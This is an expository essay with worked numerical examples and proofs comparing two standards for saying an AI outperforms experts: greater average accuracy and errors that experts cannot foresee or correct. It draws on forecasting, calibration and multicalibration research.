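# Superior accuracy and unforeseeable error: two standards for saying that AI outperforms experts

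## Two different claims about a system that beats experts

When people say that an artificial intelligence (AI) system outperforms experts at estimating something, such as a house price, a patient's risk or the chance of rain, they may mean that its estimates are closer to the truth on average. They may also mean that no expert can predict whether its next estimate will be too high or too low. A small invented example shows how these claims differ.

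Suppose a computer model estimates house prices, in thousands of dollars, and every estimate is exactly 5 too high. Human appraisers valuing the same houses are right on average, but each appraisal is either 10 too high or 10 too low, equally often. A common way to score such estimates is squared error, the average of the squared gaps between estimate and outcome. Squaring stops misses in opposite directions from cancelling out and gives large misses extra weight. The model's squared error is 25 and the appraisers' is 100, so the model is clearly more accurate. Yet anyone who knows that the model is always 5 too high can subtract 5 and get every price exactly right. Nobody can correct an appraiser this way from the track record alone, because the next appraisal is as likely to be too high as too low.

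Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, in *Noise and the Two Kinds of Error*, describe a team at a shooting arcade whose shots land close together but away from the bull's-eye. A spectator would expect the team's next shot to land in the same spot. The price model is biased in the same consistent way, whereas the appraisers' estimates are scattered but right on average. Squared error adds the square of the average miss to the variance (25 + 0 for the model, 0 + 100 for the appraisers). The total doesn't show how much of the error a well-informed person could remove.

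### The two standards in symbols

Let Y be the outcome, f the AI's estimate, h the expert's estimate, and H everything the expert knows when she judges the AI's estimate. The residual, Y − f, is positive when the AI's estimate was too low. For the price model, the residual is always −5.

The accuracy standard holds when the AI's average error, by a stated score, is smaller than the experts'. With squared error as the score, that is

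E[(Y − f)²] < E[(Y − h)²]

where E means the average over the cases in question.

The unforeseeable-error standard needs a different average, taken only over cases that look the same to the expert. Statisticians call this a conditional expectation, which the econometrics chapter *Making Regression Make Sense* defines as the population average of one quantity with another held fixed. For example, another econometrics text, *Conditional Expectation and Projection*, reports that full-time American workers in a 2009 survey earned an average of $23.90 an hour, with men averaging $26.80 and women $20.00. Someone who knows nothing about a randomly chosen worker should therefore expect a wage of $23.90. If they learn that the worker is a woman, they should expect $20.00, even though her pay hasn't changed.

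In that notation, with the bar read as "given", the unforeseeable-error standard is

E[Y − f | H] = 0.

Given what the expert knows, the AI's expected error is zero, so she cannot predict whether its estimate is too high or too low. The formula allows errors of any size, as long as overestimates and underestimates cancel out in every group of cases that she can tell apart. It also doesn't compare the AI with the expert, whose own estimate h matters only as one of the things she knows. The price model fails this test because its expected residual is −5 whatever else the appraiser has learned.

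That last verdict assumes an expert who uses all her information, including the model's past record. An appraiser who had never compared the model's figures with sale prices would not know about the 5, though she could have found it.

### Scoring probabilities

Many comparisons between AI systems and experts concern events that either happen or do not. Y is then 1 or 0, the estimate is a probability, and the Brier score is the average squared gap between the two. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

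The score comes from Brier's (1950) *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*. Brier worked at the US Weather Bureau, and he worried that scoring rules encouraged forecasters into "playing the system" by announcing whatever scored well instead of what they believed. His score removes that incentive. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and announces q, her expected score is p(1 − p) + (q − p)², which is smallest, and so best, when q equals p. A forecaster who believes 70% expects to score 0.21 if she says 70%, and 0.30 if she says 100% to sound decisive.

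Brier added the squared gaps between forecast and outcome for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scale ran from 0 to 2. The version now usually used for yes-or-no events gives scores half as large. In his example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. The forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while always forecasting a 30% chance of rain would have scored 0.42.

Calibration is a different virtue. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) calls a forecaster well calibrated if, for example, the events he rates at 30% happen 30% of the time in the long run. Dawid notes that this does not make the forecasts good. A forecaster who gave the long-run frequency of rain as his forecast every day would be well calibrated.

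Foster and Hart (2022), in *Calibeating*, sharpen the point with an artificial climate in which it rains on every odd day and never on an even one. Three forecasters are at work there:

| Forecast on odd days / even days | Calibrated? | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | yes | 0 |
| 50% / 50% | yes | 0.25 |
| 75% / 25% | no | 0.0625 |

The 75/25 forecaster is like the price model. Its Brier score is a quarter of the constant 50% forecaster's, but anyone who has studied its record can improve on it, because it always rains after a forecast of 75% and never after one of 25%. Foster and Hart prove that a simple repair works in general, even as the forecasts come in, by replacing each forecast with the frequency of rain on earlier days that had the same forecast. Over time this removes the part of the Brier score due to miscalibration and keeps whatever skill the forecaster has at telling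 wet days from dry ones.

If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is calibrated, because it rains after half of the forecasts. The errors are unforeseeable to someone who sees only the forecasts, but anyone who has noticed the alternating pattern can foresee each error a day ahead. Calibration is therefore the unforeseeable-error standard for an observer whose only information is the forecast itself, or E[Y − f | f] = 0. Experts nearly always know more than that, so they may still foresee some of a well-calibrated AI's errors. Foster and Hart cite a 1998 theorem by Foster and Vohra showing that a forecaster who knows nothing about weather can still guarantee calibrated forecasts, whatever the weather does.

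### Epistemic efficiency

The unforeseeable-error standard, as applied to AI, comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who researches and writes about the risks of advanced AI. He calls an agent epistemically efficient, relative to you in some domain, if you "cannot predict directional biases in the agent's estimates". The definition is in *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency*, an entry on Arbital, a website of explanatory articles.

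Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might not know the exact number, but we should not expect its estimate to be 10% too high. It could use the same reasoning that led us to expect that error and correct its estimate.

His main comparison is with short-term stock prices. On this view, someone who thinks he can reliably predict 10% moves over a month in the shares of large American companies is mistaken, however good his story about the economy. Prices do turn out to be wrong, sometimes badly, and then correct sharply, but no one can consistently predict when the correction will come or which way it will go. The words "relative to you" matter as much here as for AI, since a price that no ordinary investor can improve on may look plainly wrong to a company insider.

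The Arbital entry treats accuracy as an implicit requirement for such an agent. On this view, the agent must always be able to learn a model of the world at least as predictive as any that a human or human institution uses, since otherwise people could out-predict it. Whether such an agent must in fact be accurate depends on what the observer has seen.

A reader commenting under the entry argues in the other direction, from capability to efficiency. The reader assumes that an AI will not knowingly stay biased, and that a superintelligence is better than people at predicting its own remaining errors. The reader concludes that it can predict any error that people can, and will already have corrected it. This does not follow, because an AI can be better at predicting its errors overall and still miss a particular one that some person knows about. The conclusion requires the stronger assumption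 that the AI can work out everything about its errors that people can. The two assumptions differ in the same way as the accuracy standard and the unforeseeable-error standard. Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, disagree about how much efficiency matters in practice.

The same entry defines instrumental efficiency, which concerns strategies instead of estimates. An agent is instrumentally efficient if you cannot think of a better way for it to reach its goals than the one it picks. Yudkowsky's example is a modern chess program facing an ordinary player. If the program makes a move that looks strange to the player, she should take it as a sign that she has missed something.

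### Four combinations

An AI may be more or less accurate than the experts, and the experts may or may not be able to foresee its errors, so there are four cases. The appraisers' squared error is 100 throughout the table.

| | An appraiser can foresee the direction of the error | An appraiser cannot foresee it |
|---|---|---|
| **AI more accurate** | The model is always 5 too high. Squared error: 25. | The price ends up 3 above or 3 below the model's estimate, depending on last-minute bidding that nobody could have known about. Squared error: 9. |
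| **AI less accurate** | The model is always 20 too high. Squared error: 400. | The model is 20 too high or 20 too low, as if by coin toss. Squared error: 400. |

The bottom right cell depends on what the appraiser has seen. Before she sees the model's figure, she has no idea which way it will be off. Suppose the house will sell for 300, her own estimate is either 290 or 310, and the model's figure is either 280 or 320. Whichever estimate she made, 320 is above it and 280 is below it. Once she sees the model's figure, she can therefore conclude that it is too high if it is above her own and too low if it is below. This rule never fails in this example. With errors of varying size it would sometimes fail, but it would still be right more than half the time.

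An error is foreseeable if an expert who has not seen the AI's estimate can tell whether it will be too high or too low. It is correctable on sight if an expert who has seen the estimate can tell which it is. The coin-toss model's errors are correctable on sight but not foreseeable.

The reverse cannot happen to an expert who remembers what she knew before she saw the estimate. If an error averages out to zero given everything she knows after seeing the estimate, it also averages out to zero given only what she knew before. *Conditional Expectation and Projection* summarizes the rule behind this as "The smaller information set wins." If an expert who knows both the AI's estimate and her own still finds nothing to correct in the AI's, then the AI's squared error cannot be larger than hers, as proved later, so the bottom right cell is empty. A claim that nobody can foresee an AI's errors is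 therefore incomplete unless it specifies whether the experts had seen the AI's estimate.

### Which experts

"Experts" is just as ambiguous. It can mean an average expert, the best one, or a panel with pooled estimates. The price model has an expected squared error of 25, compared with 100 for any single appraiser. But if several appraisers value each house and their errors are independent, averaging their estimates divides the expected squared error by the number of appraisers. A panel of four would then match the model at 25, and a panel of five would beat it at 20.

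*Wisdom of crowds* (2020) sets out the diversity prediction theorem, which explains why panels do well: the squared error of the average estimate equals the average squared error of the individual estimates minus their variance. This holds exactly, whether or not the estimates are independent. A panel's squared error can therefore never exceed the average squared error of its members, but it can exceed that of most of them. If four appraisers are exactly right and a fifth is 25 too high, the average is 5 too high, so the panel does worse than four of its five members.

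Whether AI appears to match experts can depend on how they are compared. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* cover a tournament that the forecasting platform ran from January to April 2026. A pooled team of ten professional forecasters finished slightly ahead of a pooled team of the ten best AI bots on 99 questions, by a margin that chance could easily explain. That result could support a report that the bots had roughly caught up, but in the individual rankings, nine of the ten professionals beat every bot.

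Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting AI evaluations, developers who compare a model with people should give the human results with a measure of uncertainty. If they summarize those results with something other than the mean or the measure they used for the model, they should briefly justify the choice. They should also disclose important differences between the human and model tests, such as grading people only on questions in their own field.

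The choice of expert matters in a different way for the unforeseeable-error standard. An AI can be more accurate than experts on average and still be less accurate than the best of them. But a single appraiser who has noticed the 5 refutes the claim that no expert can foresee the price model's errors, even if ninety-nine of her colleagues have not.

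## What it means that no expert can foresee an error

The appraiser who noticed the 5 knew whether to raise or lower the price model's next estimate. An expert can know a lot about a system's errors without knowing which way to correct its next estimate.

### Direction, occurrence and size

Yudkowsky gives the example of estimating the number of hydrogen atoms in a star. The Sun has roughly 10⁵⁷, so even an estimate off by only one part in a million would miss by about 10⁵¹ atoms. Anyone can predict that a superintelligence's estimate will be wrong by an enormous number of atoms. But this gives nobody a reason to raise or lower the estimate, and the unforeseeable-error standard concerns only whether anyone has such a reason.

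An appraiser may likewise know that a model's valuation is usually off by about 5 for a flat in a block of fifty identical ones and by about 80 for a converted lighthouse. She may well want someone to value the lighthouse again, but she has no reason to expect the second valuation to be higher rather than lower than the model's.

Under this standard, foreseeing the direction of an error means knowing which way to shift the estimate to reduce its expected squared error. Knowing which kind of miss is more common isn't enough. Suppose a house will sell for 299 nine times out of ten, and for 309 the other time, when two buyers start a bidding war. A model that gives the expected price, 300, will be too high nine times out of ten, and anyone could win bets by saying so. Yet its expected error is zero, because the rare miss is nine times as large as the common one. Lowering the estimate to 299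 would make it exactly right most of the time, but would raise its expected squared error from 9 to 10. Similarly, a well-calibrated 90% forecast of rain is too low on the nine days out of ten when it rains, but its expected error is zero.

### Before and after seeing the estimate

In symbols, foreseeing an error and correcting it on sight differ only in whether the AI's estimate f is among the things the expert knows. With H leaving the estimate out, she cannot foresee the error if

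E[Y − f | H] = 0,

and cannot correct it on sight if

E[Y − f | H, f] = 0.

The in-advance condition averages over every figure the AI might give in cases that look alike to the expert, so figures that are too high can offset figures that are too low. The on-sight condition requires the errors to cancel separately for each figure.

Suppose an AI forecasts the next year's economic growth each year, and its forecast is 2% half the time and 4% the other half. Growth averages 1% after a forecast of 2%, and 5% after a forecast of 4%. Someone who knows this record but hasn't yet heard this year's forecast has no reason to expect an error in either direction. If she then hears that the forecast is 4%, she should expect growth of 5%.

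Economists were testing human forecasters for this sort of error long before anyone applied the idea to AI. In *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969) fitted a straight line, outcome = a + b × forecast, to each forecaster's record and tested whether a = 0 and b = 1. In the growth example, a is −3 and b is 2, so the AI fails this test even though its average error is zero. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) finds a similar pattern. At the bank's longer forecast horizons, the fitted line differs from the line of perfect forecasts. At one of these horizons, the two lines cross close to the bank's average forecast of 2.46%, so there is little sign of bias overall.

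Mincer and Zarnowitz also calculated how much of the error such a line could remove. One set of business forecasts of US gross national product averaged $447.3 billion over 1953–63, while the actual average was $458.1 billion. The constant shortfall accounted for 39% of the squared error and the wrong slope for another 5%. Someone who had known the line beforehand could have removed both.

Their test uses only the forecast itself. Nordhaus's *Forecasting Efficiency* (1987) also uses the forecaster's earlier forecasts. If a forecaster raises her growth forecast from 2% to 2.3%, nobody should be able to infer which way she will revise it next, because she should already have allowed for any change she could expect. In 50 of 51 tests on macroeconomic, energy and oil-price forecasts, Nordhaus found that successive revisions were positively correlated, so one rise tended to follow another. An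 observer who knew nothing about oil could therefore often predict the direction of the next revision to an oil forecast.

Researchers have since run such tests on language models. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, had a second model rate how strongly a model believed its answer at each stage of its reasoning, and checked whether the starting belief predicted the change. It should not predict the change, because a reasoner who expects to become more confident should be more confident already. In 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, the slope relating the change to the starting belief was positive, so models that leaned towards "yes" at the start tended to drift further that way. The drift was small on forecasting questions, where a starting belief 10 percentage points higher went with about 0.4 of a percentage point more upward movement per step. When two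 copies of a model debated the forecasting questions instead, none of the 18 slopes differed reliably from zero. The models tested, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, are now well behind the most capable ones.

In *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026), a language model revised its forecasts too much, unlike Nordhaus's forecasters, who revised too slowly. The researchers gave it the last 40 values of a number series and asked for the next two, then repeated this as each new value came in. The model overreacted to recent values in all six versions of the task, which differed in how persistent the series was. After it raised a forecast, the new forecast tended to be too high, so anyone who had kept the previous forecast could have corrected the new one immediately.

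An expert usually knows much more than a list of past forecasts. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) describes a doctor who works with a model trained on far more patients than she will ever meet. She can observe things that are hard to encode as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. Nobody can check the full on-sight condition here, because no two patients look exactly alike to her. The paper therefore sorts cases by only two numbers, the model's current estimate and the doctor's most recent one. Suppose she puts the chance of a disease at 60% and the model then estimates 30%. Among all such patients, 30% should have the disease. If 45% do, anyone who sees both numbers knows that the model's estimate is too low. The paper calls this condition "conversation calibration" and shows how to convert any predictive model into one that approximately meets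 it.

### Overall and within groups

A model's errors can average zero even if they all run in the same direction within each group. Suppose a price model is 10 too high on every flat and 10 too low on every house. With equal numbers of flats and houses, its average error is zero, yet an appraiser can foresee the direction of every error once she knows whether the property is a flat. An average error of zero, whether overall or within a few broad groups, is therefore weak evidence about what an expert can foresee.

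*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a lender that assigns everyone in a disadvantaged community the same probability of repaying a loan. Suppose half the members have a 90% chance of repaying and the other half a 10% chance, and the lender's program gives them all 50%. Half of them repay, so the program is perfectly calibrated for the community. A loan officer who can recognize the reliable borrowers knows that the 50% estimate is 40 percentage points too low for each of them.

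A natural remedy is to demand an average error of zero in every possible group. That asks too much, since one possible group consists of exactly the people who will repay. An AI that passed every such test would have to know all the outcomes, which it cannot learn from a limited sample. Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, instead fix a class C of tests beforehand. Each test c assigns a number to a case on the basis of its description X, for example 1 for members of some group and 0 for everyone else. Apart from small differences in notation, an AI is multiaccurate if

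|E[c(X) · (Y − f)]| ≤ α for every test c in C,

where α is a small tolerance. Since the average runs over all cases, small groups get weaker protection. A 40-point error in a group that makes up 1% of cases contributes only 0.004.

Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues introduced, also requires the errors to roughly cancel at each value of the estimate within each group. If the program gives some borrowers in a group a 50% chance of repaying, about half of them should repay. For an observer who can use only the tests in C, multiaccuracy corresponds to the in-advance condition and multicalibration to the on-sight condition. The guarantee gets stronger as C grows to include more tests, which might be every combination of four attributes or every small decision tree.

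Kim and colleagues search for leftover patterns by training a second program, the auditor, to predict the first program's residuals from the description of each case. If the auditor succeeds, they use what it has learned to correct the estimates, then audit again. They tried this on programs that classify faces by gender. An earlier project, Gender Shades, had found that commercial systems for this task were about 90% accurate overall but up to 34 points less accurate for dark-skinned women than for light-skinned men. The corrections improved accuracy for minority groups even though the auditor had no data on race or gender. The errors the auditor could find depended on how the researchers described the cases to it, since it did better with image descriptions from a separately trained network than with the classifier's own internal ones.

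Whether experts can foresee an error also depends on their computing ability. Suppose a lottery pays out if the smaller of the two prime factors of a published number ends in 1 or 3, and the number is too large for anyone to factor. An AI puts the chance of a payout at 50%. Experts have the number, and it determines the outcome, so E[Y − f | H] is either 0.5 or −0.5. The AI fails the standard as written, even though no expert can say which way it is wrong. Limiting the tests to ones that somebody can actually run solves this problem. But then the claim that no expert can foresee an AI's errors may stop being true when experts get faster computers or a better method, even if they learn nothing new about the cases.

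An expert who spots a pattern that the models have missed may therefore know something that is not in the recorded data, or she may just be combining the same data in a way the models cannot. *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction* (2024) distinguishes these explanations by which models she is compared with. She must know something outside the data if no function of it, however complicated, could reproduce the useful part of her prediction, but if only simple models have failed to reproduce that part, either explanation is possible.

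The observer's access to the AI also matters. In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork and Rothblum (2020) imagine testers who try to tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random with the AI's stated probabilities. For example, if an AI gives every day a 50% chance of rain, a tester compares the real weather with a series of coin tosses. *Metric Entropy Duality and the Sample Complexity of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) describes the "no-access" version, in which a tester sees the case and the outcome but not the prediction. Stricter versions let testers see the prediction or query the AI. Dwork and Rothblum argue from their results that auditors of risk-scoring programs should be able to query the program, because a file of its past predictions is not enough.

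### Yes-or-no answers

Knowing that an AI often errs is less useful when it answers only yes or no, because reversing an answer helps only when the chance of error is above one half. Suppose an AI reads scans and answers "cancer" or "no cancer", and a radiologist knows that it is wrong on 5% of scans in general but on 30% of those from one old machine. If she reversed all its answers for that machine, she would be wrong on 70% of them.

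Correcting any known bias in an AI's probabilities improves their expected accuracy. If 70% of the patients to whom the AI gives a 90% chance of cancer turn out to have it, the radiologist can replace 90% with 70% and lower the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.21. Her yes-or-no answer would still be "cancer". An expert may therefore find nothing to correct in an AI's yes-or-no answers even when its probabilities are plainly too high.

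When a question has more than two possible answers, knowing that the AI is probably wrong may not help an expert choose a better answer. Suppose an AI is right on 40% of a certain kind of four-option question, and the other three options are equally likely. Each of those then has a 20% chance of being correct, so the AI's answer is still the best choice, even though it has a 60% chance of being wrong.

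The threshold of one half also depends on both mistakes being equally bad. If missing a cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy, a doctor should order a biopsy whenever the chance of cancer is above 10%. She should then overrule a "no cancer" prediction even when she knows that such predictions are wrong only 15% of the time. Collina and colleagues have a version of their condition for such choices, which sorts cases by the action that the model's prediction favours and the action the doctor last proposed. With two possible actions, "biopsy" and "no biopsy", the model's errors must cancel within each of only four groups.

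### Patterns found afterwards

With enough searching, someone can find a pattern in any set of past errors. Suppose a model's errors on ten houses are equally likely to be too high or too low, and an analyst compares them with 1,000 irrelevant yes-or-no features, such as whether the house number is odd. If the features are as random as the errors, each has a 1 in 512 chance of matching all ten, with "yes" always going with errors that are too high or always with errors that are too low, so the analyst should expect to find about two that do. Each of those has only a 50% chance of correctly predicting the direction of the error on the eleventh house.

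Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give an example of a complaint that is possible only in hindsight. A program predicts the weather for ten winter days a year ahead, giving an 80% chance of rain on each day in one city and 20% in another. It then rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor objects that her sunny days were just as sunny as the other city's, so the program should not have given them a higher chance of rain. But nobody could have picked out those days a year earlier, so nobody could have foreseen the program's error on them.

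An error counts as foreseeable only if the expert can state a rule that predicts it before she sees the outcomes, and the rule then works on cases she didn't use to find it. Kim and colleagues build this into their audit by drawing fresh data for each round, and they warn that a flexible enough auditor will eventually fit noise. New cases can also mislead if someone chose them because the AI fails on them. Even a rule that passes may stop working later. Mincer and Zarnowitz point out that correcting a forecaster by his past average error helps only if his method and the process he is forecasting stay much the same.

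With language models, the cases must also be new to the AI. In *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) estimated how likely a model was to have learned the outcome of a past case during training. They had it predict stock returns from news headlines and companies' investment spending from earnings call transcripts. Its forecasts were more predictive where it was more likely to have learned the outcome, but this link was no longer statistically significant for cases after its training data ended. If an expert can foresee no errors in a language model's forecasts of past events, the reason may be that the model already learned the outcomes in training.

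### Leaning on purpose

A forecaster may also know about a bias and keep it. Suppose a house is equally likely to sell for 290 or 310, and the forecaster's penalty is the square of her error, multiplied by 1.5 if she overestimates. Her best estimate is 0.4 × 310 + 0.6 × 290 = 298, although she knows that the expected price is 300. The expected residual is therefore +2. Anyone who knows her penalty can foresee it and add the 2 back, but she holds no false belief about the house.

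Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, looked for such leaning among 108 participants in the US Survey of Professional Forecasters, 90 of whom underpredicted economic growth on average. The usual test, which assumes that overpredicting and underpredicting are equally costly, rejected rationality for nearly 30% of the forecasters at the 5% level. When Elliott and colleagues allowed the costs to differ, the share fell to about 5%, which is what chance alone would produce. Most estimates implied only a modest difference, with overpredicting growth between equally costly and a little over twice as costly as underpredicting it. A firm that builds up stock for a boom that never comes might well weigh the two errors that way.

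In a much smaller survey that recorded where forecasters worked, the six academics leaned less than forecasters in banking and industry, who may have had more to lose from a miss in one direction. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it. The main survey has only a few dozen forecasts from many of its forecasters, and Elliott and colleagues caution that their test could easily miss real mistakes in records that short. A lean can also hide a mistake. If a forecaster's method gives figures that are too high and she lowers them by the same amount, the two cancel and the usual test detects neither.

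An AI whose training punished overestimates more than underestimates could have good reason to keep a bias toward low estimates. An expert who knew how its developers had trained it could then foresee that its estimates would tend to be too low. This also weakens the Arbital reader's argument, which assumed that an AI will not knowingly stay biased.

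## When one standard implies the other

An expert who knows something that an AI doesn't may be able to foresee its errors and still make larger ones herself, because she handles the rest of the evidence badly. An expert may also be more accurate than an AI and have no idea which way it will err. If we score estimates by squared error, we can show with a few lines of algebra when one standard implies the other.

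### A more accurate AI with foreseeable errors

Suppose a house's price differs from the local average by Y = X + U. X is the part that a database of floor areas and past sales can explain, and U is the part that an appraiser notices on a visit. X and U are independent, with means of zero and variances of 9 and 1.

The AI has only X, and its estimate is f = X. Its residual is U, so its squared error is 1. The appraiser knows both X and U, but she gives the database only half the weight she should and reports h = X/2 + U. Her error is X/2, so her squared error is 9/4. The AI easily meets the accuracy standard. Yet because the appraiser knows U, she knows how far off the AI is and in which direction. If a house impresses her on the visit, the AI's estimate is too low. The AI is more accurate only because she underweights the database, since an appraiser who combined the same information perfectly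 would make no errors.

*Auditing for Human Expertise* (Alur, Laine and colleagues, 2023) uses much the same set-up, but its expert registers only whether X and U are positive or negative, and her judgement is noisy. The paper shows that an algorithm that sees only X can beat her even after the best possible linear rescaling of her predictions, but her predictions still contain information about U that the algorithm lacks.

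The AI in the house example is also perfectly calibrated, because the houses it values at a given price sell for that price on average. Diebold and Lopez (1995), in *Forecast Evaluation and Combination*, call such a forecast partially optimal. Nobody can predict its errors from the information used to make it, but someone with other information might. They add that in practice people can test only for partial optimality, against larger and larger sets of information, and not for full optimality.

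### The correction weight

Suppose someone moves the AI's estimate a fraction w of the way towards the expert's, to f + w(h − f). The remaining error is (Y − f) − w(h − f), and its expected square is

E[(Y − f)²] − 2w E[(Y − f)(h − f)] + w² E[(h − f)²].

As w varies this traces a parabola, whose lowest point is at

w = E[(Y − f)(h − f)] / E[(h − f)²].

The correction weight w is positive if outcomes tend to fall on the expert's side of the AI's estimate. Adding w(h − f) to the AI's estimate f, where h is the expert's estimate, lowers the expected squared error by w² E[(h − f)²], so the expert's estimate can improve the AI's whenever w is not zero.

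In the house example, h − f = U − X/2. The numerator is E[U²] = 1 and the denominator is 1 + 2.25 = 3.25, so w is about 0.31. Pooling the two reports reduces the AI's squared error from 1 to about 0.69, even though the appraiser's report alone is much less accurate than the AI's.

Bates and Granger published a formula for this weight in 1969. Clements (2017) explains in *Sir Clive W.J. Granger’s Contributions to Forecasting* that the formula requires only the size of each forecaster's errors and the correlation between them. The errors here are uncorrelated, so each report's weight is inversely proportional to its squared error.

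The appraiser knows more than the improvement to 0.69 suggests. Her report contains all of U and half of X, so adding half the AI's figure to it gives X/2 + U + X/2, which is exactly Y. The correction weight doesn't reflect this because it is restricted to averages whose weights sum to one. Clements notes that this restriction makes sense when each forecast already uses its own information well, which is not true of the appraiser's.

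The weight also has a simple link to the accuracy standard. The expert's error is Y − h = (Y − f) − (h − f). Squaring this, taking averages and rearranging gives

w = 1/2 + (E[(Y − f)²] − E[(Y − h)²]) / (2E[(h − f)²]).

A comparison of average errors therefore shows only whether w is above or below one half. If the AI and the expert are equally accurate, w is one half, unless they always give the same estimate. So when an AI has just caught up with an expert, someone who sees both estimates can improve on either. According to Clements, if two unbiased forecasts are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, their average has a squared error 10% below that of either.

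If the AI is more accurate, w is below one half, but it can be positive, zero or negative. Average squared errors of 1 for the AI and 2.25 for the expert are compatible with any weight from −2 to 0.4. At −2, the expert always misses in the same direction as the AI and by half as much again. If the AI estimates 100 and she estimates 99, the house will sell for 102, so the best correction is to move the AI's estimate away from hers by twice the gap. To tell whether an expert could have corrected the AI, readers need the average squared gap between the two sets of estimates as well as the two average errors.

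### Errors that nobody can correct on sight

The accuracy standard does follow if an expert has seen the AI's estimate and still has no way to correct it. Her own estimate is among the things she knows, so she also knows the gap h − f. If the AI's expected error is zero given everything she knows, then it is zero whatever the gap, and E[(Y − f)(h − f)] = 0. The correction weight is therefore zero, and her squared error becomes

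E[(Y − h)²] = E[(Y − f)²] + E[(h − f)²].

As in Pythagoras' theorem, the squares add: the expert's squared error equals the AI's squared error plus the average squared gap between their estimates. If the AI's squared error is 16 and the average squared gap is 9, the expert's squared error must be 25. The two can be equally accurate only if their estimates always agree.

The proof holds however she arrived at h. For example, h could be the average of her colleagues' estimates, if she has seen them, or the figure she settles on after studying the AI's estimate. Neither can have a smaller squared error than f.

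An expert who is more accurate than an AI can therefore always correct the AI's errors on sight. A direct proof uses the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, by which the average product of two errors can't exceed the product of their root-mean-square sizes. Let a be the root-mean-square error of the AI and b that of the expert. The numerator of w equals a² minus the average product of their errors, so it is at least a² − ab, which is positive whenever b is smaller than a. The formula containing one half gives the stronger result that w is then greater than one half.

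To apply this correction, she needs to know the weight or be able to estimate it from the AI's record. The problem is harder for someone who doesn't know how good the AI is.

### Unforeseeable errors from a less accurate AI

An expert who hasn't yet seen the AI's estimate is in a different position. Let h now be her best possible estimate, the average outcome given everything she knows, with a squared error of 1. Suppose the AI's estimate is f = h + N, where N is noise with a mean of zero and a variance of 2, independent of everything else. For example, the AI might copy her estimate and add noise to it.

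The AI's squared error is 1 + 2 = 3, three times hers. But she can't tell beforehand whether the noise will push its estimate up or down, so E[Y − f | H] = 0 and she can't foresee its errors. Once she sees f, she can subtract her own estimate to find N, then remove N from f. The correction weight is 1, so the best correction discards the AI's estimate and leaves her own.

In general, an AI's errors are unforeseeable in advance exactly when E[f | H] = h. Its estimate is then the expert's best estimate plus a departure she can't predict. The departure may be noise, as here, or it may reflect information she lacks. An AI that had read a structural survey of the house would also depart from her estimate in ways she couldn't predict, and it could be more accurate than she is. She couldn't tell this AI from the noisy one before seeing their estimates.

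### What calibration adds

We can use the AIs' records to distinguish these cases. If an AI is calibrated, so that E[Y − f | f] = 0, and its errors are unforeseeable, then it is at least as accurate as the expert.

The proof compares how widely the two sets of estimates vary. Since E[f | H] = h, multiplying by h and averaging gives E[fh] = E[h²]. Therefore

E[(f − h)²] = E[f²] − 2E[fh] + E[h²] = E[f²] − E[h²].

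The left side can't be negative, so E[f²] is at least as large as E[h²].

Calibration gives E[Yf] = E[f²], so the AI's squared error is E[Y²] − E[f²]. The expert's best estimate is calibrated too, so its squared error is E[Y²] − E[h²]. The AI's error is therefore no larger than the expert's, and the difference is again the average squared gap, E[(f − h)²].

Widely varying estimates are a sign of knowledge when they come from a calibrated source. A calibrated AI that values one house at 200 and another at 400 must be able to tell cheap houses from expensive ones, because otherwise the prices would not match its estimates on average. An AI whose errors are unforeseeable gives estimates that vary at least as much as the expert's best ones. If it is also calibrated, it must know at least as much as she does about how prices differ. Since h is the best estimate she could make, the AI is also at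 least as accurate as whatever she actually reports.

A less accurate AI whose errors are unforeseeable must therefore be miscalibrated, with high estimates that tend to be too high and low ones that tend to be too low. If we fitted a straight line to its record, as Mincer and Zarnowitz did for forecasters, the slope would be below 1.

Suppose the expert's best estimates have a variance of 8. The AI's garbled copies of them then have a variance of 10, and the slope is 8/10, so a house that the AI values at 10 above the average sells for 8 above it on average. With about 26 past cases, the shortfall in the slope would reach twice its standard error. If the expert's estimates had a variance of 200 instead, the slope would be 0.99, and reaching that point would take about 600 cases. The miscalibration is always there, but it may be hard to detect when the noise is small compared with the real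 differences between cases.

An AI can pass both tests and still make errors that an expert can correct on sight. Suppose the AI values every property at either 290 or 310. The table below gives the sale prices for the four combinations, which are equally common.

| | AI's estimate: 290 | AI's estimate: 310 |
|---|---|---|
| **Flat** | 300 | 300 |
| **House** | 280 | 320 |

The AI is calibrated, because properties that it values at 290 sell for 290 on average, and those it values at 310 sell for 310 on average. Its errors are also unforeseeable to an appraiser who knows only whether the property is a flat or a house, since its estimates and the prices both average 300 for each type. Her best estimate is 300 for every property, which gives an average squared error of 200, compared with 100 for the AI. The correction weight is zero, so averaging the AI's estimate with hers doesn't help. But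 once she sees the AI's estimate, she can correct it perfectly by changing it to 300 for a flat and moving it 10 further from 300 for a house. A correction weight of zero therefore means that moving the AI's estimates a fixed fraction of the way towards the expert's won't improve them, but other corrections may.

### Forecast encompassing

Economists have long asked whether combining a forecast with a rival would improve it. Clements traces the idea to Nelson (1972) and Granger and Newbold (1973). In their terms, a forecast is conditionally efficient with respect to a rival if the best combination of the two gives the rival zero weight.

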